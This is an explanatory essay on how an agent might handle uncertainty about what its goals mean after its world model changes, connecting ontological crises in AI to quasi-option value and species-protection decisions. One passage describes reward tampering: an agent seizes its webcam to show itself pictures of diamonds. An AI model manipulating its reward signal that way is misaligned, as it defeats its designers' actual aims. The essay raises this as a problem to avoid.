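# Keeping options open when an agent does not know the right interpretation of its values

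## What is the problem, and how could keeping options open help?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a company or a program. It needs a *world model*, or *ontology*, which is the set of entities, states and transitions it uses to describe and predict the world. It also needs a way to rank outcomes, usually a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states.

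A utility function assigns numbers to the states of one particular model. An agent that learns may later replace that model with a better one that has different states, and the original function is not defined on the new states. Sometimes the agent can translate the goal into the new model in several sensible ways that call for different actions, and the original instruction does not determine which is right. Each translation is a *value interpretation*, or *reading*, of the goal. One response is to keep options open by avoiding irreversible actions, protecting the ability to pursue each reading, and waiting until it is clearer which one is right.

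### Models, states and rewards

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and defines it broadly as anything that an agent has learned about its environment and that helps it understand, predict or decide. This can include how the environment is structured, what state it is in or how it changes. Such a model need not capture everything. A model of the atmosphere, for example, keeps only what matters for the forecast, so a goal defined in terms of that model can refer only to what it keeps.

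The usual formal setting for decisions over time comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides time into steps. A *state* describes the situation at one step, including everything about the past that affects the future. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in that state. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over the long run. A *discount factor*, usually a little below 1, shrinks a reward for each step the agent has to wait for it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *optimal value* of a state is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from that state under any policy.

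In a corridor of four locations, for example, the state is the agent's location and the actions are "left" and "right". The agent gets a single reward of 1 when it reaches the right end, where the task stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, from the left end, because the agent needs three moves to reach it. If the agent wastes its first move by bumping into the left wall, it needs four moves and the reward is worth 0.656. No policy does better than 0.729, so that is the optimal value of the left end. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a discount factor of zero would consider only its immediate reward. At the left end, such an agent would have no reason to move.

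A designer usually has to choose the states, and Sutton and Barto concede that such choices are "at present more art than science". When an agent learns its own model, the states are not chosen in advance. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining an agent's utility function over a model that the agent must first learn, and he accepted the drawback that the designer must write the goal before the model is known.

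A designer may not be able to avoid this by building an agent with no world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals with a bounded rate of failure, its choices encode an approximate transition function, which gives the probability that an action in one state will lead to another. The approximation gets more accurate as the agent masters longer sequences of goals. The proof assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out irreversible actions, and it takes the list of states as given. It therefore supports the claim that capable agents make detailed predictions, but does not show which entities those predictions will be about.

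### When the goal no longer fits

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the standard statement of the problem. An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent adopts a new world model in which its goal is not well defined. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its programmers can write the utility function in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent now predicts the world better but can no longer work out how good any state of it is.

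One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model it holds. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the outside world, whereas the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital's website of explanatory articles about AI alignment, gives the example of an agent whose goal is for its webcam to show diamonds. The agent can take control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

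Temperature may be a kinder case than de Blanc's example suggests. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when an agent can be certain that a concept in its model will be recoverable from another agent's model, given that both agents make the same predictions about some shared observations. Suppose the observations concern two well-separated chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium. The concept has to meet two conditions:

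- Once its value is known, learning about one chunk gives no further information about the other.
- Its value can be worked out from either chunk alone.

Temperature meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell proved that any other model whose hidden variables satisfy the first condition must therefore contain enough information to determine the temperature. They also proved that this is not guaranteed for a concept that fails the second condition. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. An agent that moves from classical to quantum physics can therefore expect to find temperature again, provided the two models agree about the gas. Many goals concern things that do not meet both conditions. One example is the number of fish in a lake with two separate basins, if a count in one basin does not reveal the count in the other. Such a goal may still translate to the new model,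 but the agent has no guarantee that it will.

Arbital's main example shows what can go wrong even when the translation looks easy. Programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei tell an agent to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. After the discovery of nuclear physics, it seems like common sense to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. But carbon-14 also has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, with two more neutrons. The old goal doesn't determine whether it counts, because the old model had no neutrons in it. Arbital calls attaching an old goal to a new model *utility rebinding*, and argues that this step can settle a question of value while appearing to settle a question of fact. The entry compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once one thinks of minds as made of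 parts, some of which chimpanzees have.

A commenter on the entry objected that the problem arises only from writing goals directly into a hand-built model. The commenter argued that an agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same mechanism again under a new physics. That seems right for locating carbon in the new model. The mechanism helps much less with carbon-14, because nothing the agent learned before the discovery distinguished a goal that includes the isotope from one that leaves it out.

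In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested thinking of a gain in capability as a change, presumably an improvement, in the agent's world model. On that view, the problem of such crises grows as the agent becomes more capable. Armstrong added that after extreme changes it may be very unclear what the agent should do.

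### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc also tried to automate the translation, on a case small enough to check by eye. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. Its sensors register only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers the corridor has five locations.

His method looks for a *stochastic map*, written φ, which takes each state of the new model to a set of probabilities over states of the old one. The new utility of a state *s* is the average old utility of its counterparts *o*, weighted by those probabilities:

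U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over all old states o

A program searches for φ together with a second map, from old states to new ones. φ translates a new state into the old model, the old model predicts the result of a move, and the second map translates that prediction back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and translated states should produce matching sensor readings. De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and searched by hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that help.

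The search reached several answers, depending on where it started. The first three columns below give the best of ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc did not consider, "stay in the left half of the corridor", which meant location 1 or 2 in the old model.

| New location | Old counterpart (probability) | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the left half |
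|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 (1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 (1) | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's own goal, the result matches intuition, with the right end keeping utility 1 and every other location getting 0. The middle location is split about evenly between two old counterparts because it is equally far from both ends and the sensors cannot distinguish it from its neighbours. The split does not affect its utility here, since both counterparts had utility 0.

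For the left-half goal, the figure of 0.503 could mean that the middle location is about half as good as the first two. It could also mean that the location is fully acceptable on one reading and worthless on another, and that the agent does not know which reading is right. An agent that maximises the average will behave the same way in both cases. The second case is different because the agent has something to find out, and so has a reason to avoid actions that would be disastrous on the reading it thinks less likely. Arbital recommends that an agent in this position ask its programmers about the ambiguity instead of optimising for a probabilistic mix. De Blanc's 0.503 measures how closely the structures of two models match, so treating it as the probability that the programmers meant one thing and not another requires an extra assumption.

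A mechanical translation can also discard a reading that a person would consider. De Blanc allowed, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might instead stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it thought, but his map gives that location a utility of exactly 0. He called the method ad hoc and acknowledged that it covers only one class of models and becomes impossible to compute for large ones.

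### The lake

Pärnpuu (2016), in the thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that the problem includes many problems of unequal difficulty, and that one wide class of them comes from changes in how detailed the model is. The corridor case belongs to this class, as does the following invented case, which has higher stakes.

The owners of a lake give a steward agent the job of keeping the lake's fish thriving. Its world model contains one kind of fish. Under that model, keeping fish plentiful and securing the future of the kind amount to the same thing, so nobody has to say which is the goal. Then the steward learns that the lake holds two look-alike lineages, each in its own basin. It could open a channel between the basins. More fish would thrive, but the lineages would interbreed and merge, and closing the channel later would not restore them.

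The goal could still mean two things. The steward has a credence (degree of belief expressed as a probability) of 0.9 that it refers to the number of fish, and 0.1 that it refers to both lineages persisting.

| | Goal meant the number of fish (0.9) | Goal meant both lineages (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the channel now | +10 | −40 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = +5 |
| Do not open it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

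A one-period delay multiplies value by 0.9, so opening the channel next period without learning anything in the meantime is worth 4.5 today.

If the steward must make a permanent choice now, expected value favours the channel, with a one-in-ten risk of destroying what the steward was supposed to protect. The reason to wait is that the steward might learn which reading is correct before the lineages merge. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open for this reason *quasi-option value*.

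The table makes a large assumption by putting +10 for extra fish and −40 for a lost lineage on one scale. That scale is stipulated, because the owners' instruction gives no way to weigh one against the other. If the loss were −90, the value of opening the channel would be exactly 0, and if it were any worse, the steward should leave the basins alone. Changing the stipulated number can therefore reverse the decision even when every belief about the fish and the owners stays the same.

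The set-up also assumes that exactly one reading is correct. The essay *Value uncertainty* distinguishes uncertainty about what someone values, which an improved ontology can produce, from *value conflict*, in which a person holds two conflicting values. If the owners wanted both more fish and two lineages, investigation would not reveal a single correct reading. They would need to decide on a trade-off, and waiting for evidence would only postpone that decision.

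### What the hedge consists of

"Keep your options open" combines three pieces of advice. One is to prefer actions that can be undone. An action is *irreversible* if, after taking it, the agent can no longer return to some earlier state, or some earlier level of achievable value, without unacceptable effort or loss. Opening the channel is irreversible in this sense.

Another approach is to protect the agent's ability to serve each reading. Optimal value measures this ability as how much the agent could still achieve if a given reading turned out to be correct. Under the fish-count reading, the steward loses nothing by opening the channel, but under the lineage reading, opening it locks in −40. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an algorithm based on the same idea. It penalises actions that change how well an agent could pursue goals other than its own.

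The remaining piece of advice is to delay the commitment.

In the lake all of this points the same way, towards leaving the channel shut for now, which makes it easy to treat the advice as a single policy. Small changes to the story pull it apart:

- An action that is easy to undo can still cost the agent a reading: the steward lends the lake's only aeration pump to a neighbour for a year, one basin runs out of oxygen, and the returned pump does not bring back the lineage that lived there.
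- An irreversible action can leave every reading within reach, as when the steward establishes secure populations of both lineages in other lakes and only then opens the channel.
- Delay can itself be what closes an option, because if one lineage is already dying out, a steward that waits for certainty about its goal will lose that lineage without having done anything at all.

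## When is it better to wait than to act now?

In the 1970s, economists worked out an answer for a decision much like the steward's, which was whether to build on wild land. Planners usually built if the average future benefit they estimated from building was greater than that from leaving the land alone. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and in another paper Claude Henry, showed that this method leads to too much building when the building can't be undone and planners may learn more about the land later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, conceded that he had used the method himself, along with "generations of benefit/cost analysts".

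### A choice in two periods

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, present the argument in notation Hanemann had introduced a few years earlier. A planner can develop a share d₁ of a tract in the first period and a further share d₂ in the second. Neither share can be negative, so the planner cannot undo development. The planner knows the first-period benefit, B₁(d₁). The second-period benefit, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depends on the total share developed and on an unknown factor, θ. Benefits are linear in the amount of development, so the planner can do no better than to develop all of the tract (1) or none of it (0).

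If the planner develops everything now, there is nothing left to decide:

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Here E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. If the planner holds off and learns nothing in the meantime, the best available choice is whichever option is better on average:

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If the planner holds off and learns θ before the second period, the planner can choose the better option in each case:

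V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

V̂(0) can never be smaller than V*(0), because a planner who knows θ is free to ignore it and choose as an uninformed planner would. (The general mathematical fact is Jensen's inequality.) Quasi-option value is the difference:

QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0) ≥ 0

The prospect of information therefore raises the value of waiting without changing the value of developing now. It can turn a decision to develop into a decision to wait, but not the reverse. Even a project with a positive expected value is worth postponing if V̂(0) is larger than V(1). The planner doesn't have to be risk-averse, because every step compares expected values.

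In the original problem, θ was a fact about the land, such as whether a plant growing there would turn out to be useful. It can also be a fact about what someone wants. In *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler (2002) lets a person's preferences differ across possible states of the world, so the person doesn't know what they will prefer until they learn which state has occurred. In the lake example, θ is the correct reading of the owners' instruction. Unlike Mäler's person, who finds out when the state occurs, the steward may never learn what the owners meant. For now, we assume the steward will learn this for certain by the next period.

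### What the steward should do

As before, opening the channel now is worth 5, and opening it next period without learning anything is worth 4.5. If the steward waits and learns the correct reading, it will open the channel only if the goal was the number of fish. The chance of that is 0.9, and the +10 would then come one period late, which multiplies its value by another 0.9, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

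Quasi-option value is therefore 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6, and the net gain from waiting is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1. The difference of 0.5 is what the steward loses on average by getting the channel a period later. The net gain is 3.1 because waiting postpones the +10, which lowers the expected value by 0.9, and avoids a one-in-ten chance of losing 40, which raises it by 4.

This result is less sensitive to the stipulated loss of 40 than the permanent choice is. The permanent choice changes at a loss of 90, but if the steward expects to learn the answer, waiting is better than opening now for any loss above 9. With the loss at 40, the steward should wait if its credence in the lineage reading is more than about one in forty.

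Quasi-option value may be smaller in real cases. In a partly hypothetical calculation, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) put it at $328 million for a Mexican site where a wild relative of corn grows, when the expected future benefits of development were about $3.1 billion. On these figures, a planner should develop the site only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by at least $328 million.

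Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher first introduced quasi-option value as a tax to correct the mistake of a planner who ignores the prospect of learning. A steward that makes this mistake compares 5 for opening the channel with 4.5 for waiting, and opens it. If it has to pay a tax of 3.6 for opening, it compares 1.4 with 4.5 and waits. The difference is now 3.1, the true net gain from waiting.

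Freeman, another economist, disputed that quasi-option value was always positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net gain from waiting, which can be negative. Suppose the loss from merging the lineages were 5 instead of 40. Opening the channel now would then be worth 8.5, and waiting with full learning would still be worth 8.1. The steward should open it now, even though quasi-option value is 0.45. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point in their original paper, arguing that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits and that the planner should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

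### Three things called "option value"

The oldest of the three comes from Burton Weisbrod, who in 1964 described an extra value that people place on keeping a good available when they aren't sure they will want it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines this as the difference between the most a person would pay in advance and their expected benefit. Suppose a villager has an even chance of wanting to visit the lake next year, and a visit would be worth 20 to her. Her expected benefit is 10. If she would pay at most 11 today for guaranteed access, Weisbrod's option value is 1. If she would pay at most 9, perhaps because she hates paying for a trip she never takes, it is −1. Someone indifferent to risk would pay at most 10, so the option value would be zero. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, likewise attributes Weisbrod's value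 to risk aversion. It doesn't depend on anyone learning anything, and the steward, which maximises expected value, can ignore it.

Quasi-option value concerns learning, while the value described in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* concerns the freedom to postpone an investment. They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option and can no longer wait to see what happens. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the most the firm can get if it can wait and learn, minus the most it can get if it must invest now or never.

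Their example is a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 today. Next period the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives both kinds of value for the factory, which has the same structure as the lake:

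| | Lake | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5 | 600 |
| Act next period without learning | 4.5 | 545 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 8.1 | 773 |
| Quasi-option value | 3.6 | 227 |
| Dixit-Pindyck value | 3.1 | 173 |

If the firm waits, it builds only if the price of widgets goes up. Building today would make a good profit on average, but waiting is worth more because the firm avoids spending 1,600 on a factory and then selling widgets for 100.

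### Are the last two the same?

Fisher argued in his 1997 paper that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value are equivalent, but he later conceded that they are equal only in special cases, after Mensink and Requate (2005) found flaws in the proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. There is good reason to expect the two to be related, because being able to postpone a decision and being able to learn by waiting are each valuable only in combination with the other. If the two values were equal, environmental economists could borrow results from the much larger literature on financial options.

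Fisher's algebra fails in the lake example. He took the best value available with learning, the larger of 5 and 8.1, and subtracted the best available without it, the larger of 5 and 4.5. He then cancelled the value of acting now, which appears in both pairs, leaving 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6. The cancellation isn't valid because acting now is the best choice without learning, so the correct difference is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1. If delay didn't reduce these values, the steward could get 9 by waiting to learn and 5 by opening without learning, now or later, and both option values would be 4.

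Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes quasi-option value as the value of learning given that one postpones, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of postponing given that one will learn. To decide using quasi-option value, Traeger adds it to the *simple option value*, which is the value of still being able to act next period even without new information. In the lake example, the quasi-option value is 3.6 and the simple option value is 4.5. Acting now is worth 5, which is less than their sum of 8.1, so the steward should wait. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, the rule is simply to wait whenever it is positive. If it is zero, one still has to check whether the project is worth doing, since the value is also zero for some projects that are never worth doing.

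The 2015 finance paper concludes that quasi-option value has "only limited use" in applied work, partly because the measure ignores what the chooser could gain by acting immediately. Suppose the owners offer the steward a bonus of 4 for opening the channel this period. Opening now is then worth 9, so the steward should no longer wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value falls to zero, but quasi-option value is still 3.6. The paper argues that adding the correction needed to make a decision amounts to doing the Dixit-Pindyck calculation.

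This criticism of quasi-option value as a decision rule seems right, and defenders of quasi-option value had already accepted much of it. In 1985 Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that a proper decision analysis produces quasi-option value as a result, rather than needing a separate estimate of it as an input.

But quasi-option value does measure the value of information to planners who don't develop now. In 1989 Fisher and Hanemann suggested estimating it by asking such planners how much they would pay to learn about future benefits. If the owners forbid the steward to open the channel this period, it should pay up to 3.6 to learn the correct reading before the next period. If the steward is free to open the channel now, it should pay at most 3.1, because its alternative to waiting for the answer is worth 5 instead of 4.5.

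This is an example of a general result. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision, and at least as large. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, had reached the same conclusion. The result is clearest when acting now is the best choice with or without the prospect of learning, as in the version of the lake where the loss is only 5. Quasi-option value there is 0.45, but the value of information is zero because the steward will open the channel before any information arrives.

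Hanemann's claim that quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information holds under his own definition of the value of information. The 2015 paper says he was wrong, citing projects that would lose money today but will probably be profitable later. For these projects, quasi-option value can be smaller than the Dixit-Pindyck value. But the objection treats the Dixit-Pindyck value as Hanemann's value of information, and the two differ for these projects. Dixit and Pindyck compare an informed chooser with one who must act now or never, whereas Hanemann's uninformed planner can still act later, which is what one would want to do with such a project.

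### When the action is a matter of degree

So far the steward has had to open the channel fully or not at all. If it could choose the width, the argument for waiting would hold in fewer cases. Hanemann warned that some of his conclusions change when the level of development can vary continuously.

The main result here is a theorem that Larry Epstein published in 1980, which Mäler explains. Suppose the steward picks a width now, learns something, and then picks a final width that is no narrower. The theorem looks at how the value of a little extra width now depends on what the steward will believe later. Better information means opening the channel less at first if that value is a concave function of those beliefs, and more if it is convex. Roughly, "concave" means that extra width is worth less on average across several sharp beliefs than under the one vague belief they average out to. If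 the function is neither concave nor convex, the theorem doesn't apply.

Mäler proves that the usual conclusion still holds if the benefits of the two periods add up and both show diminishing returns. Extra width now can only cause problems later, because a steward that turns out to want a wide channel would have dug the extra width anyway, while one that wants a narrow channel is stuck with one that is too wide. More information helps the steward notice that the channel is too wide, but not make it narrower.

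The conclusion can fail if an action now changes what the steward can do later. Suppose it can't open the channel this period, and can open it next period only if it first digs a permanent approach trench, which reduces value by 6. The trench doesn't connect the basins. If the steward expects to learn nothing, the opportunity to open the channel is worth 4.5, so it shouldn't dig. If it expects to learn the correct reading, the opportunity is worth 8.1, so it should dig. The prospect of learning can therefore be a reason to do something irreversible, because information makes flexibility more valuable and an agent sometimes has to take a permanent step to gain that flexibility.

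Graham-Tomasi found that without further restrictions on the model, better information does not always lead to more flexible choices, and quasi-option value can be negative, which he called surprising. This is consistent with the earlier proof that quasi-option value is never negative, because he defines the term differently. He defines it as the tax that would make a planner who ignores better information act like one who uses it. If the planner should be doing more now, the tax is negative, making it a subsidy. In the all-or-nothing case, the tax equals the value of learning.

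### When waiting is the wrong choice

In slides on investment decisions, the economist Jinhua Zhao lists four conditions for waiting to have value. The payoff has to be uncertain, delay has to bring information, the chooser has to be able to delay, and the investment has to be impossible or costly to reverse. If the steward will never learn what the owners meant, delay brings no information, so waiting is worth 4.5 and the steward should open the channel now. But it doesn't need to be sure of getting an answer. If it will open the channel next period unless a conclusive answer has arrived by then, waiting is better as long as the chance of such an answer is above about 14%.

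The information must also be able to change the decision. Graham-Tomasi showed that in his model the prospect of better information has no effect if everything one might learn is good news, or if all of it is bad. If the steward would open the channel whatever an investigation found, the investigation is no reason to keep the channel shut.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Freeman made this objection to Arrow and Fisher, as did Miller and Lad. Fisher and Hanemann accepted in their 1985 reply that it strengthens the case for some development. In their example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. They thought such cases were less common than they might seem. People usually resolve uncertainty about the benefits of preservation by doing research, which doesn't require developing the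 site.

They also pointed out that whether to wait depends on how much development is needed. Suppose the owners can't say whether they mind the lineages mixing until they have seen the hybrids. The steward could breed a few in a pond and show them to the owners without putting either lineage at risk. But if only opening the full channel would do, the steward would learn nothing by waiting and would have no reason to wait. Opening the channel would reveal the correct reading, but too late to be useful.

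Money spent on protecting the environment can be impossible to recover, so the value of waiting can also be a reason to delay protection. The OECD chapter describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) about improving the water at Clear Lake in Iowa. To measure the value of waiting, they estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the improvement now instead of deciding a year later, when they would know more about what it was worth to them. The compensation was more than 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement, though the sample was only 158 people, so the figure is uncertain.

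In climate policy, both acting now and waiting cause irreversible losses. People often argue for delaying controls on emissions because the science is advancing quickly and money spent on controls can't be recovered. The OECD chapter replies that warming is also irreversible and continues during the delay. It recommends weighing both losses in the same decision, along with the chance that waiting will increase the damage. The right choice depends on the size of each loss, how likely it is, and how much one will learn before it happens, not on irreversibility alone.

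The steward would face the same problem if the bank between the basins were eroding and the lineages were about to merge on their own. Doing nothing would then have the same result as opening the channel, which is worth 5. To keep its options open, the steward would have to build a barrier. It could remove the barrier later for free, but it could not recover the cost of building it. Waiting for the answer with the barrier in place would be worth 8.1 before subtracting that cost, so the steward should build the barrier if it costs less than the difference, 3.1, and otherwise let the lineages merge.

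## What does the protection of species of unknown value show?

Nobody knows what most wild species are good for, or which of them people will come to care about. Extinction is permanent, at least until someone succeeds in recreating a lost animal. Economists, courts and legislators have had to decide how much to spend on preserving such species for more than fifty years, which makes species protection the longest practical trial of keeping options open.

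### A canyon and a dam

The economist John Krutilla began his career at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams. In 1958 he and Otto Eckstein compared rival plans for damming the Snake River at Hells Canyon, and treated the appeal of the wild canyon as outside economics. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how Krutilla changed his mind. In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), Krutilla argued that if people would feel poorer for the loss of a canyon or a species, that loss is an economic cost like any other, even if they never go to see it.

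Krutilla gave two further reasons to favour preservation. A country that leaves a valley wild can still dam it later, but damming it is irreversible. Technology also keeps producing substitutes for timber and electricity but not for wilderness, so the value of wild places should rise relative to the value of developing them. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, credits Krutilla with first drawing economists' attention to extinction.

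Krutilla soon had a chance to apply this. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent a dispute over another Hells Canyon dam back to the federal regulator and ordered it to consider whether anyone should build there at all. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) couldn't price everything the dam would destroy, so they calculated how much the wild canyon would have to be worth in its first year for preserving it to be worth as much as building the dam.

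The traditional method, which held the values of the dam and of preservation constant, favored the dam. It valued the dam at $2.9 million a year, while the measurable benefits of leaving the canyon alone, all from fishing and hunting, were $895,000 in the first year. Fisher and colleagues instead assumed that the dam's advantage would shrink as other power stations became cheaper to run, and that demand for wilderness would grow until the canyon was full of visitors. On their central assumptions, preservation needed to be worth only $80,122 in the first year to outweigh the dam, and the measured benefits were eleven times that amount.

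They reported that reasonable changes to the inputs didn't alter the conclusion. At their preferred discount rate of 9%, the required figure ranged from about $52,000 to $147,000. In every case in that range, however, the value of wilderness grows quickly. They estimated that the dam was worth $13.8 million in total, after allowing for technical progress. If the wilderness provided a constant $895,000 a year for ever, it would be worth only $9.9 million, less than the dam. Growth of about 2.5% a year would be enough to make the wilderness worth more.

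The best-known early calculation in favour of preservation relies on a forecast and on irreversibility, but not on the prospect of learning, which entered the argument with the two-period model two years later. A planner who can foresee regretting a dam should sometimes refuse to build it even though it would pay today. Fisher and colleagues also pointed out that a decision to preserve can be revised, for example if energy stopped getting cheaper. The oil crisis of 1973 soon put the forecast of cheaper energy in doubt, and the canyon could still be dammed. Congress made it a national recreation area in 1975.

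### A rule that needs no estimate of value

The Hells Canyon method needs at least one measurable benefit, and an obscure beetle may not have one. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at Berkeley, had proposed a different approach, the *safe minimum standard*, in 1952. Under it, a society should keep each living resource above the level at which its decline becomes irreversible. For a species, that means enough animals and habitat to sustain it. Richard Bishop gave the rule its usual form in 1978, which is that a society should preserve the species unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large.

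To follow this rule, the steward would need to know what it gives up by keeping the channel shut, which is the +10 from extra fish. It wouldn't need the credence of 0.1 or the stipulated loss of 40, the hardest numbers in the example to defend. If the steward had to make a permanent choice today, it would open the channel to maximise expected value, but under the safe minimum standard it would keep the channel shut unless going without the extra fish were intolerable, for example because a village depended on them.

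The word "unacceptably" is the problem. If a cost is unacceptable whenever it exceeds the expected benefit of the species, the rule is ordinary cost-benefit analysis and again requires all the missing numbers. If no cost is ever unacceptable, the rule is a ban. Bishop wanted a limit somewhere in between, and he accepted that economics alone couldn't determine it, because the people who would suffer most from an extinction haven't been born. (His own argument for the rule looked at worst cases and was related to minimax regret.) Someone therefore has to decide how much is too much, and in the United States the decision-maker has changed several times.

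### Who decided about the snail darter

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they do is likely to jeopardise the existence of a listed species. That year, the zoologist David Etnier found a small fish, the snail darter, in a stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam would flood. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, and opponents of the dam sued.

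In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the dam, which was more than 80% complete. The Court read the Act as requiring the government to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", according to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026). The majority quoted a congressional report that called the value of genetic heritage "quite literally, incalculable", since studying species might answer questions that nobody had yet learned to ask. This is an argument for keeping options open at any cost, even when nobody knows anything about their value.

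Within five months, Congress limited this protection by creating the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials who could let a project go ahead even if it threatened a species. It was soon nicknamed the "God Squad". Mondaq's *Interior Secretary Convenes Endangered Species Committee* (2026) says that the project must have no reasonable alternative, its benefits must clearly outweigh those of options that would spare the species, and it must matter to a region or the nation. The agency must also not have made any "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources". That last condition is a sensible response to Tellico, where the strongest argument for finishing the dam was the money already spent on it. Without the condition, an agency would have a reason to build quickly, because it could then use the money it had spent to argue for an exemption.

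The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption. The economist Charles Schultze, one of its members, observed that the dam wasn't worth finishing even counting only the remaining cost. Later that year Congress exempted the dam from the Act through a clause in a spending bill, which President Carter signed. The dam was operating before the end of the year, as Defector's *This Week in Maligned Little Fish* notes.

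The one body responsible for weighing the costs found that the dam was a poor investment with or without the fish. Congress overruled it because enough legislators wanted the dam, so it's hard to read this as a society discovering that preservation cost too much. How well an "unless the cost is unacceptable" clause works depends on who applies it, and here Congress was free to ignore the costs.

On 31 March 2026, the committee met for the first time in more than 30 years and unanimously exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had found that national security required the exemption, and under the Act the committee "shall" grant one after such a finding. No earlier exemption had used this provision. In effect, his finding replaced the weighing of costs and benefits that the other route to an exemption requires.

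The species at risk is Rice's whale, of which fewer than 100 remain. Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026) explains that the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded in 2020 that the oil and gas activity would jeopardise the whale. A court threw out that assessment in 2024, partly because it had underestimated the risk of oil spills. Environmental groups then challenged the replacement, but in June 2026 a court dismissed their case because the exemption had made it moot. *DC Court Says It Can't Hear Gulf Species Exemption Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that another court dismissed a challenge to the exemption itself without deciding whether the exemption is lawful, because it held that only an appeals court could hear the case.

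### When the classification changes

The steward in the lake thought there was one kind of fish and then discovered two, whereas biologists studying the snail darter concluded that two recognized species were one. In *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon*, Ghezelayagh and colleagues (2025) classed the snail darter as a population of the stargazing darter, which naturalists had described in 1886 and which has a wider range. Yale Scientific's *Little Fish, Big Dam* (2025) describes how Thomas Near, a senior author of the study, counted the fin rays and the scales along the sides of preserved specimens before DNA sequencing confirmed his suspicion. "There is, technically, no snail darter," Near told the New York Times, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A Tiny Endangered Fish Delayed a Dam's Construction in the 1970s*.

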